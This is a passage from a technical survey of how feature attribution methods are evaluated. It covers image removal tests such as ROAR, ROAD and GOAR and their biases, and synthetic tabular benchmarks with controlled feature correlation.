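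If the bank also uses the combined model to make its decisions, the explanation describes the model in use. The bank must then run every model in the set for each prediction, and a newly trained set could still reverse the order of two features with nearly equal scores.

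## Testing attributions by removing features

A ranking that stays the same after retraining can still be wrong. On images, the most common check is a removal test, in which researchers remove the features with the highest scores and see how much worse the model performs:

1. Compute an attribution for each image and rank its pixels.
2. Replace the top 10% of the pixels with an uninformative value, such as the average colour of the dataset.
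3. Record the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, or its confidence in the original class.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels, and plot performance against the share removed.
5. Draw the same curve for other attribution methods and for a random ranking.

The better the attribution, the faster its curve should fall. Researchers also run the test in reverse, removing the least important pixels first, in which case a good attribution should keep the curve high. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note that the two orders test opposite ends of the ranking. A method may find the few most important pixels and still rank the rest badly.

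The two orders can also disagree because features are redundant. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are copies of each other and the model is

f = 0.6 · max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 · x₃

For an input of (1, 1, 1), removing x₁ (setting it to 0) leaves the output at 1, while removing x₃ lowers it to 0.6, so x₃ looks more important. But keeping only x₁ gives an output of 0.6 and keeping only x₃ gives 0.4, which makes x₁ look more important. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that standard versions of these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of test is not neutral and must be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

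### With and without retraining

When removing features lowers a model's accuracy, the cause may be the lost information or the model's reaction to inputs unlike its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sara Hooker (not the Hooker of the permutation studies) and colleagues measured how much each contributes. Their network classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar inputs.

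Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The paper that proposed ROAR applied it to 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network) all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did not help, but two of its variants did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

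The researchers also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four contained the signal. They ranked the other twelve first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the signal features. Hooker and colleagues took this as proof that retraining is necessary, but accuracy without retraining may also have fallen because the removals damaged the original model. All 16 features shared a strong disturbance, and the model needed the twelve as suppressors to cancel it. Retraining, like dropping a column and refitting, does not test how the original model uses its features.

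### Two identical features

This matters most when features are redundant. Suppose the target is a fair coin flip, x₁ and x₂ both equal the target, and x₃ is an unrelated coin flip. A model predicts the target from x₁ alone, so the correct attribution is (1, 0, 0). The table gives the average accuracy after removal for this attribution and two incorrect ones, with ties in the ranking broken at random.

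| Attribution | One feature removed, no retraining | One feature removed, retrained | Two features removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), correct | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| (½, ½, 0), shared | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| (0, 0, 1), noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without retraining, the correct attribution scores best, because the model's predictions are no better than chance once x₁ is removed. With retraining, removing x₁ has no effect, because the new model uses x₂ instead. The correct attribution then scores no better than the one that ranks noise first. After two removals, the shared attribution scores best, because it always ranks both copies above x₃, while the correct attribution does not rank x₂ above x₃.

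Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) make this objection to retraining in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They also object to testing without retraining, because in cases like the fraud alarm with two warning columns, whichever input is removed first looks useless.

Hooker and colleagues knew that redundant features could make a good ranking score poorly. They suggest testing many levels of removal and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy of a feature is removed. For models that explicitly select features, they also advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining. That would solve the example, but nobody has a list of ignored inputs for an ordinary neural network. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because it evaluates which features are informative in the data, while the methods they compared are meant to describe a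 particular model.

### When the mask reveals the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the test is also flawed because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test paints over the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The retrained network can read the class from the position of the painted area, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution fails the test.

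They describe the effect with mutual information. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels have gone, and x′ the picture after removal and filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that the retrained network can use, which limits its accuracy. The first term on the right is what the picture adds for someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second term is what the mask reveals about the class. The third is what the mask still adds for someone who has seen the filled picture, so it is large only if the filling hides the mask.

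In the left-or-right example, with two equally common classes and an uninformative background, the mask contains 1 bit of information about the class. If the filled area is visible, the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the new network can classify every image correctly even though the object has been removed. If the filling hides the mask completely, the sum is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

To see how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures. When the removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, another small network could tell them from the original ones with almost no errors, so the filled pictures still revealed the masks.

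### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, uses the correlation between pixels. In CIFAR-10, a pixel has a correlation of 0.89 with the pixels directly beside, above and below it, and 0.82 with its diagonal neighbours. The method replaces a missing pixel with

x = ⅙ · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

Each missing pixel has an equation that sets it to an average of its neighbours, and solving all the equations together handles neighbours that are also missing. Added noise keeps a network from recognising the filled pixels as exact averages.

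Rong and colleagues compared this filling with a constant colour, using eight attribution methods. The table shows the rank correlation between the results of different versions of the test, where 1 means two versions rank the methods identically.

| Versions compared | Constant colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
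| Retrained and not retrained, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and not retrained, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, changing the order of removal could reverse a method's ranking. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad ranked last of four related methods when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least important pixels were removed first. A mask that reveals the class would have this effect because it keeps accuracy high in both orders. High accuracy counts against a method when the most important pixels are removed first, and in its favour when the least important are.

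Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings when they used the better method of filling in removed features. They call the resulting test remove and debias (ROAD). It evaluated one attribution method in 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

The agreement between versions is a clear improvement, but it does not prove that the rankings are right, since versions with the same bias would also agree. Filling in missing pixels from their neighbours may introduce such a bias. Neighbouring pixels predict a single missing pixel almost exactly, but not the middle of a large missing patch. The test should therefore favour attributions that highlight solid patches over those that highlight scattered pixels.

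### Why blurred maps score well

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a strong bias of this kind in ROAR. On photographs of 200 bird species, they removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle. With half of each picture removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for rectangles. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. Because accuracy fell further with rectangles, ROAR rates them as a much better attribution, even though neither way of choosing pixels uses any information about a model.

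The researchers then blurred real attribution maps with two simple filters. The filters used only the maps, so they could not add information about the model, yet one improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the other in 74. For ROAD, the figures were 78 and 76. In the unblurred maps, roughness alone (how much neighbouring scores differ) accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

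The blurring result has another possible explanation. Averaging can remove noise, so a blurred map may rank pixels better even though it contains no extra information. Noise removal can't explain the result for random rectangles, so that result is the stronger evidence of bias.

The bias may also partly explain the earlier ranking of methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best-performing methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) contains a similar hint, as smoothing the maps from its proposed method improved that method's ROAR result to match those of the two methods that had been slightly ahead.

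### The geometric criticism

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to completely removing pixels one at a time. Suppose two pictures from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel, by 2 in another, and nowhere else. An attribution of (1, 2, 0) matches this difference and (2, 1, 0) does not, but both get the same result because the classes remain distinguishable until both pixels are removed. The result also depends on the coordinates used to describe the pictures. If a single coordinate described the position along the line between the two pictures, removing it would be enough to make the classes indistinguishable.

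They demonstrated the problem with 64 features that average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3 around each average. Any one of these features classifies about 97% of cases correctly, so a retrained model loses little accuracy when the others are removed. ROAR and ROAD gave the same results for an accurate gradient as for gradients with a lot of added noise. However, all 64 features are equally informative, so no ranking of them is better than another. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is only to rank them.

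Their alternative, GOAR, shifts each image in the direction opposite to its attribution, changing all the pixels at once in proportion to their scores. A diffusion model then makes the image realistic again, and a new network trains on the results. Without the diffusion step, every method looked worse than random, because the network could recognise the pattern the shift left.

GOAR did distinguish the accurate gradient from the noisy ones. On real data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad performed best. This may partly reflect the design of the test, since a gradient gives a direction in which to change an image and integrated gradients does not.

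### What recent studies say

According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025), one reason ROAR rates well-founded methods below random is that it ignores the meaning of negative scores. Suppose 60% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in a collection of photographs wear a collar. A collar is evidence for a dog, so it gets a positive score in pictures of dogs and a negative score in pictures of cats. Removing the pixels with the highest scores deletes the collars from the dogs and leaves those on the cats. Every remaining collar is then on a cat, so the retrained network can use a collar as a sure sign of a cat.

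This fits the original ROAR experiments, in which squaring the scores, which discards their signs, moved the basic gradient methods from worse than random to slightly better.

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest before retraining. They compared three gradient methods on three image collections, with 90% of the pixels removed. Integrated gradients ranked first every time, while under ROAR its rank ranged from first to last. They consider this evidence for the new test because theory favours integrated gradients, but that assumes the result the evaluation is supposed to establish. The test also fills removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may help it. The outline of the kept pixels can still reveal the class, which now favours the method being tested. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels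 and found that it barely distinguished the methods.

A version that retrains only the last layer of the original network, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also handles redundancy better, because the earlier layers stay fixed and a network that ignored x₂ cannot easily start using it. In this version, integrated gradients did well on a convolutional ImageNet classifier but no better than random on a transformer ImageNet classifier. A method that passes a removal test on one architecture may therefore fail on another.

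Researchers have not settled on one test. Sarpong and Commey still call ROAR one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for off-distribution inputs, though they note that it takes a lot of computation. Many new attribution methods are tested without retraining. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, removes pixels in both orders, most important first and least important first. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses ROAD's method of filling in removed pixels to measure how much confidence a classifier keeps when given only the top 10% or 20% of pixels.

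Two papers on video avoid some of the problems with filling in removed features. *READ* (2026) reports one test that fills the removed regions with the clip's average and another that omits them from the model's input, which its type of model allows. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new version of the input without the feature being tested and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of random elements.

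### Making the model use a known feature

Zhou and colleagues change the dataset instead, so that an accurate model has to use a feature they have chosen. They used photographs of birds, in pairs of species that are easy to confuse:

1. Replace the labels with random ones, so that nothing in the original photographs predicts them.
2. Alter part of each photograph that now has a positive label, for example by adding a watermark.
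3. Train a network. If it is much more than 50% accurate on new photographs, it must be using the alteration.
4. Measure what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, falls in the altered area.

The random labels prevent the problem of the two identical features. In an earlier test, other researchers used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal, and they treated the background as the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so it was unclear whether the correct attribution was the background or the animal.

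The area where the watermark would appear also counts as correct in the unaltered photographs, because a network can recognise the negative class by the watermark's absence.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks using five kinds of alteration (blurring, brightness, hue, pixel noise and watermarks). About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the altered area. None of the five attribution methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered area. That area covered 40% of the picture on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

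The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. Their scores for the altered area also did not rise reliably as the networks became more accurate during training, although the networks must have been relying on that area more. SHAP with watermarks was the main exception.

Attention weights did even worse in a similar test on beer reviews. The researchers labeled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks were over 97% accurate, but in the first run articles received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

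The standard is slightly too strict for some of the alterations. To detect an unusually bright part of a photograph, a network may compare it with its surroundings, which then act as suppressors and arguably deserve some credit. This matters less for watermarks, which are recognisable on their own. The test also evaluates the attribution method rather than any particular attribution. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use it to check that their method can find a known feature before they apply the method to the real model.

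### What a removal test can show on images

A removal test without retraining can show that a particular network depends more on the top-ranked pixels than on others, but only if a control removes random patches of about the same size and shape. Scattered random pixels are too weak a comparison. Removing only a small share of the picture is also safer. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15% of the pixels to limit the effect of off-distribution inputs.

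Removed pixels may still matter even if the output does not fall. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) studied attribution methods that find the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's output. They proved that, for an ideal classifier, these methods recover exactly the informative pixels if the classifier is robust to the erasure of irrelevant pixels and the informative pixels are not redundant. They can train a network to be robust to this erasure, but the attribution then describes the adjusted network. The informative pixels in photographs are usually redundant, as the 63.5% accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels suggests.

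With retraining, the test measures how well a new network can predict the class from what remains of the image, including the outline of the removed area. A large drop in accuracy means that the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image could not replace. It does not show that the original network used those pixels, because removing random rectangles also causes large drops.

Neither version can identify which of several near-identical neighbouring pixels a network relies on, so the results are more meaningful for patches than for single pixels. Small differences between attribution methods are also hard to interpret when one method produces smoother maps than another. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the roughness of the maps alongside the scores. An analyst can also blur all the maps to a similar roughness before comparing them.

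## Building tests on tables with known correlation

Several problems with removal tests on photographs are easier to avoid in tables. A table with five columns has only 32 sets of features, so a researcher can compute exact Shapley values by evaluating the model on all of them. Retraining also takes little compute. In one benchmark described below, 200 rounds took about seven hours on a single graphics processor. And if a test removes the same columns from every row, a retrained model cannot use the pattern of removal to predict the class.

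Simulated tables have a further advantage, which is that the researcher chooses how the features are distributed. If they are jointly normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then the missing features R, given the known features S, are also normal, with

mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

Conditional Shapley values can be calculated from the table's known distribution, without estimating it. When the features are independent, marginal and conditional replacement agree, so both kinds of method have the same correct answer. The researcher can then calculate how much the two answers diverge as the correlation rises.

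Simulated images can also have noise with a known correlation, as in the test of PatternLocal. But edges, contrast and the smoothness of the attribution maps affect image results, and table columns have none of these.

The simplest tables with independent features are the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, which have 12 yes-or-no features and list each of the 4,096 possible combinations once. This makes the features exactly independent, whereas two independently generated columns in a random sample of 1,000 rows typically have a correlation of about ±0.03. Flipping a value always produces another row in the table, so masking this way cannot create an off-distribution input.

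### Correlation as a setting

In 2021, Liu and colleagues released *XAI-Bench*, a software library that generates tables and tests attribution methods on them. In their main experiments, the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The tables have five features, 1,000 training rows and 100 test rows. The target is a linear function, a sum of curves, or a step function of the features. They ran each experiment ten times.

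The main measure, called faithfulness, works on one row at a time. For each of the five features, it takes the difference between the model's output and the expected output when that feature is unknown and the other four are known. It then correlates the five differences with the five attribution scores. A result of 1 means the scores are proportional to the differences, apart from an added constant. Random scores give a result of about 0 on average.

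For a neural network trained on the linear data, most methods scored above 0.9 when the correlation ρ was 0. Scores generally fell as ρ rose, and LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when ρ was 0.99. MAPLE, which fits a linear model to similar training rows, stayed fairly stable on the two nonlinear kinds of data.

Liu and colleagues compared five measures at a correlation of 0.5, using a network trained on the sum of curves. Higher values are better for every measure except infidelity, which measures how badly the attribution scores predict the change in output when noise is added to the features.

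| Method | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | ROAR | Match to exact Shapley values | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.810 | 0.050 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.465 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.432 | 0.711 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.019 |
| L2X | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.365 | −0.014 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.329 | −0.127 | 0.126 |
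| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.380 | 0.004 | 0.114 |

Here, conditional SHAP means the empirical method of Aas and colleagues. L2X trains a network to select informative features. breakDown adds features one at a time, starting with the one with the largest effect.

The measures disagree sharply. L2X had the second-best infidelity but did no better than random scores on faithfulness or the match to Shapley values, probably because it was trained on only 1,000 rows, while its designers used a million. Monotonicity checks whether the effects of the features, as they are revealed, follow the order of their scores. Its results deserve little weight, because it hardly separates any method from random scores and the paper's formula counts the opposite cases from those in its description.

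### How much of the fall comes from the measure?

This definition of faithfulness uses conditional replacement, which draws new values for some features based on the values of the rest. SHAP, as usually computed, and LIME ignore the dependence between features. Their faithfulness scores would therefore fall as the correlation rose, even if they perfectly estimated the quantities they are designed to estimate.

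Suppose the model is f = 2x₁ + x₂, the features have a correlation of 0.9, and the input is (1, 1.2). The exact marginal Shapley values are 2 and 1.2. Given x₂, the expected value of x₁ is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so hiding x₁ changes the output by 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. Given x₁, the expected value of x₂ is 0.9, so hiding x₂ changes the output by 0.3. Hiding x₂ has the larger effect even though x₁ has the larger marginal Shapley value, so the correct marginal attribution gets a faithfulness of −1, the worst possible. If the features were independent, the changes would be 2 and 1.2, and the same attribution would get 1. The exact conditional Shapley values at a correlation of 0.9, which are 1.37 and 1.83, also get 1.

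The effect becomes stronger as ρ approaches 1. All five features then have almost the same value, and this shared value largely determines the marginal scores. The changes depend on the small differences between each feature and the other four, and these differences are nearly independent of the shared value.

The published results do not show how much of LIME's fall is due to the choice of target. XAI-Bench also includes marginal versions of its measures, so repeating the experiment with them would help separate the two explanations. Any fall that remained would be harder to blame on the target. The choice of target may also explain some of conditional SHAP's lead in the table, since the exact Shapley values used for comparison are conditional too.

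Liu and colleagues also simulated two real tables. For the wine quality table, they drew features from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix as the real features, and took the quality ratings from the most similar real wines. The simulated columns resembled the real ones fairly well, with an average divergence of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this comparison covers one column at a time, so it doesn't test whether the relationships between columns are realistic.

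On the simulated wine table, conditional SHAP had a correlation of 0.945 with the exact conditional Shapley values, the highest of any method. But it did worst of all methods on a version of ROAR, a removal test, scoring 0.549 compared with 0.698 for random attributions.

### Keeping the background fixed

Many real columns are not normally distributed. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) used a copula to choose each column's distribution separately from the correlations between columns. Their tables have informative features that determine the target, redundant features that are random weighted sums of the informative ones, and nuisance features that are independent noise.

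In one experiment, researchers kept the target function fixed, with the product x₁ · x₂ as its main term, and compared two uncorrelated, uniformly distributed features with two whose correlation was about 0.5. The network's SHAP values appeared to shrink when the features were correlated. The difference almost disappeared when they recomputed the values using the uncorrelated table as the background, the sample from which SHAP draws values for missing features.

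The product alone shows why. Let c be the average of x₁ · x₂ in the background. With no features known, the expected output is c, and with only one known it is 0, because the other averages 0. Each feature's marginal Shapley value is therefore

(x₁x₂ − c)/2

For uniform features between −1 and 1, the model's average output c is 0 without correlation and about 0.17 at a correlation of 0.5. This lowers each score at the input (1, 1) from 0.5 to about 0.42, even though the model is unchanged. A researcher who changes the correlation should therefore check whether the scores changed because of the model or because of the average output they are measured against.

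Barr and colleagues then added two redundant and two nuisance features to the uncorrelated table and trained a new network. The scores of the informative features changed substantially, and adding the scores of the other features did not restore the original values. This result is weaker evidence about SHAP, because the new network could actually use the redundant features.

### Rebuilding the model from its attributions

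Another way to judge an explanation is to try to reproduce the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned each explanation into one curve per feature. They predicted the output for a new row by adding up the curves' values for that row. They measured R² between these predictions and the model's outputs on rows not used to produce the explanation.

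The researchers compared four methods. A partial dependence plot shows the average output when one feature is set to each possible value and the others keep their values from the data. ALE curves add up small local changes in the output. SHAP and LIME produce scores for single rows, so they averaged the scores of rows with similar feature values to obtain curves.

Selbæk and Hammer proved that, when features are independent, adding partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary that treats each feature separately. In all five simulated designs with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence, by an average of 0.005. SHAP was better on 12 of 13 real tables, by an average of 0.096. They conclude that dependence between features determines which method does better.

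The product x₁ · x₂ can again illustrate this. Suppose both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. Both partial dependence curves are flat, because each feature multiplies an average of zero, so the rebuilt model has an R² of 0. A row with a large positive x₁ tends to have a positive x₂ as well, however, so averaging the marginal SHAP scores of rows with the same x₁ gives the curve

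0.3 · (x₁² − 1)

The curve for x₂ has the same form, and the sum of the two curves has an R² of 0.70. The best possible pair of curves would reach 0.78.

In this example, SHAP's advantage comes from averaging over real rows, in which one feature carries information about the other. It does not mean that SHAP describes the function more accurately. Selbæk and Hammer tested for this effect of averaging by averaging the model's own outputs in the same way, without any attribution. After a regression rescaled the curves, these averages scored 0.781, compared with 0.805 for partial dependence and 0.823 for SHAP. Averaging alone therefore can't explain SHAP's results, but it may contribute to SHAP's lead over partial dependence. Rescaling also reduced that lead from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of it came from differences in the size of the curves.

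Comparing the simulated and real tables does not isolate the effect of dependence between features either, because the tables also differ in their functions and columns. The researchers simulated correlated features but do not report how SHAP and partial dependence compared on those designs.

A more controlled test of partial dependence used tables with known correlation between features. These tables had 2,000 rows and eight normally distributed features, and the variance of the signal was the same at every level of correlation. The following table shows how much rescaling the partial dependence curves improved R², as a percentage of the original R². Rescaling should not help when the features are independent.

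| Correlation | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 59.0 | 38.0 |

At a correlation of 0.85, the original curves reproduced the tree models well, with an R² of about 0.9. The R² was only 0.54 for the neural network and 0.62 for the support vector machine, which also has smooth outputs. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that smooth models extrapolate to extreme values on unlikely combinations of features, while trees repeat values from their training data. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results for shuffled columns in the housing table. An analyst can use the same calculation to check a real table for dependence between features, as long as they compare the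 improvement with that of the same kind of model on independent features.

### Measures that prefer a damaged explanation

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures. They damaged each curve by adding noise, or by shuffling its values so they no longer matched the right feature values. A useful measure should rate the original explanation above the damaged one. The table shows how often each measure did so on the 13 real tables, where guessing would give 50%. The noise is in units of each curve's standard deviation.

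| Measure | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| R² of the rebuilt model | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% |

Faithfulness correlation, which Kavak and Wachinger used for images, is a measure based on random groups of features. Max-sensitivity measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly.

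The shuffled curve usually scored better on infidelity, although it assigns attributions of the same sizes to the wrong feature values. L2X's good infidelity result in the XAI-Bench table is another reason not to rely on this metric alone. Sparseness and complexity both give better scores to attributions concentrated on a few features, and noise often increases this concentration. These two metrics describe how simple an explanation looks, so they cannot replace a measure of faithfulness.

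Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because a measure can detect a shuffled curve and still be biased towards marginal or conditional scores for the reasons above. The test may also suit some measures better than others, because the researchers damaged the curves rather than the original scores.

### Errors without correlation

To tell whether correlation caused a poor attribution, a researcher needs to know how large the errors are without it. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested five methods on three simulated tasks with 20 features, 5,000 rows and three classes. In two of the tasks, only the first five features affected the class, and in the third, only the first six did. The paper calls the others pure noise and standardises all the features. This implies that the features are independent, but the paper never gives their joint distribution.

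In the linear task, each class's score was a weighted sum of the five informative features. Katakam added noise to the three scores and assigned each row to the class with the highest score. The other tasks used curves and products of features. The table shows the average share of absolute attribution that fell on noise features in correctly classified test rows.

| Method | Linear | Curves and products | Interactions |
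|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Input times gradient | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |
| Equal scores for all features | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.700 |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. It multiplies the gradient for a row by a matrix that summarises the gradients of the training rows, which suppresses directions that matter little on average. It then multiplies each feature's result by that feature's distance from its mean.

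Integrated gradients placed about 25% of the attribution on noise features even in the linear task. This may be an error in the method or a correct description of the network, because the known answer comes from the function that generated the data, and the trained network is a different function. Katakam trained the networks, which had four hidden layers and no dropout, for 200 rounds. They reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but only 84–85% on new rows in the two nonlinear tasks and 92% in the linear one. To fit every noisy label, a network has to learn patterns that don't exist in the underlying function, and the noise features can help it do this.

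Katakam attributes the gap in the nonlinear tasks entirely to label noise. Label noise limits accuracy on new rows, but it does not explain how the network fitted the noisy training labels. It also seems too small to explain all the errors in the linear task. With independent normal features and weights of the stated size, the noise should cause errors in roughly 5% of rows on average, but the networks got 8% wrong.

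A second mismatch would remain even without overfitting, because the attribution methods explain the network's score for the predicted class, while its predictions depend only on the differences between the three class scores. Adding 5x₇ to all three scores would leave every prediction unchanged, but x₇, a noise feature, would then receive credit. Attributing the difference between two class scores would avoid this problem.

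AGOP-IxG's low share of noise is therefore ambiguous. If the network uses noise features for a given row, a method that suppresses them describes the data more accurately but the network less accurately. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by building models directly to match its simulated data, so the known answer describes the model itself.

Katakam also applied ROAR to two real tables, Adult and a table of credit card defaults, removing up to half the columns. Each method's score is the area under its accuracy curve, where lower is better. Scores ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on Adult and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit table. Integrated gradients ranked first on Adult but fourth on the credit table, while AGOP-IxG ranked last on Adult and third on the credit table.

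Dividing each area by the removal range of 0.5 gives the average accuracy, which was 79–80% for Adult and 75–77% for the credit table. The original networks had accuracies of 81.5% and 77.4%, so removing columns had little effect whichever method ranked them. About 78% of the people in the credit table did not default, so the original network did no better than predicting "no default" for everyone. With so little accuracy to lose, the test could hardly distinguish good rankings from bad ones. Katakam's results also don't include a random ranking for comparison.

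### Removing columns with three safeguards

Hameed and colleagues developed a more careful removal test for tables, without retraining the model. It follows the same steps as the test for images, but replaces one feature at a time until none of the original values remain. They rank features either separately for each row or once for the whole table, using average absolute scores. They choose the replacement values independently of the attribution baseline, so that the test does not favour methods whose baseline matches those values.

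The first safeguard is a model trained on shuffled labels, which shows how well a model can perform without useful information. Its performance appears on the plot as a horizontal line. If the curve falls below this line, the replacement values are probably causing the original model to make false predictions on off-distribution inputs.

The second safeguard is four columns of random numbers, which they add before training. A real feature that ranks below the best of these columns probably has little importance. They mark that column's position on the curve with a vertical line, and the part of the curve after it deserves little attention. The third safeguard is a curve from removing the features in random order.

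They tested the procedure on one simulated and four real tables, using Deep SHAP, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. One replacement rule set each feature to its median, or to the most common category. Another drew a random value from the column, and a third used the value furthest from the original. To measure how badly each rule misled the model, they calculated the area where the curve lay below the shuffled-label line and to the left of the random-column line.

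| Replacement | Ranking for each row | Ranking for the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Random value from the column | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Furthest value | 0.024 | 0.012 |

The furthest-value rule produced an area at least three times as large as either of the other two rules did. Under this rule, performance on the simulated table collapsed within the first 15% of features, which would look like excellent attribution to anyone who judged only the curve's steepness. The other two rules produced a gradual decline, close to the one expected from the known coefficients.

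The safeguards catch severe extrapolation but do not guarantee realistic inputs. Replacement values, whether medians or random draws from a column, are still chosen without regard to the other features. This can produce impossible rows, and a model can still perform above the shuffled-label level on them. The random columns are independent of the real ones, so they cannot be used to test whether a method gives too much credit to noise correlated with a useful feature. Adding noise columns with a known correlation to real features would test this.

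The choice of attribution baseline also mattered. For row-by-row rankings, the average area between the random-order curve and the attribution's curve was 0.229 when the baseline rows came from the opposite class, 0.195 for ordinary training rows, 0.081 for the median and 0.037 for the most similar rows. A larger area means a faster loss of performance. But a baseline of similar rows is suited to finding the features that distinguish a person from their closest neighbours, and these may not be the features whose removal reduces accuracy most. Scores with a small area do poorly on this removal test but may still identify those distinguishing features.

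### A recipe for varying correlation

To find out how correlation affects an attribution method, a researcher has to change ρ and keep as much as possible of the rest fixed:

1. **Choose a function.** Include some features with no effect, and at least one product of features, since a linear function hides many problems with extrapolation.
2. **Generate the features.** Use the same number of columns and rows each time, with correlations such as 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. XAI-Bench accepts ρ as a setting.
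3. **Explain the function directly.** This keeps the model exactly the same at every correlation and removes training errors from the comparison.
4. **Compute both exact answers.** Score each method against the marginal or conditional values that it is meant to estimate, and report the distance between the two.
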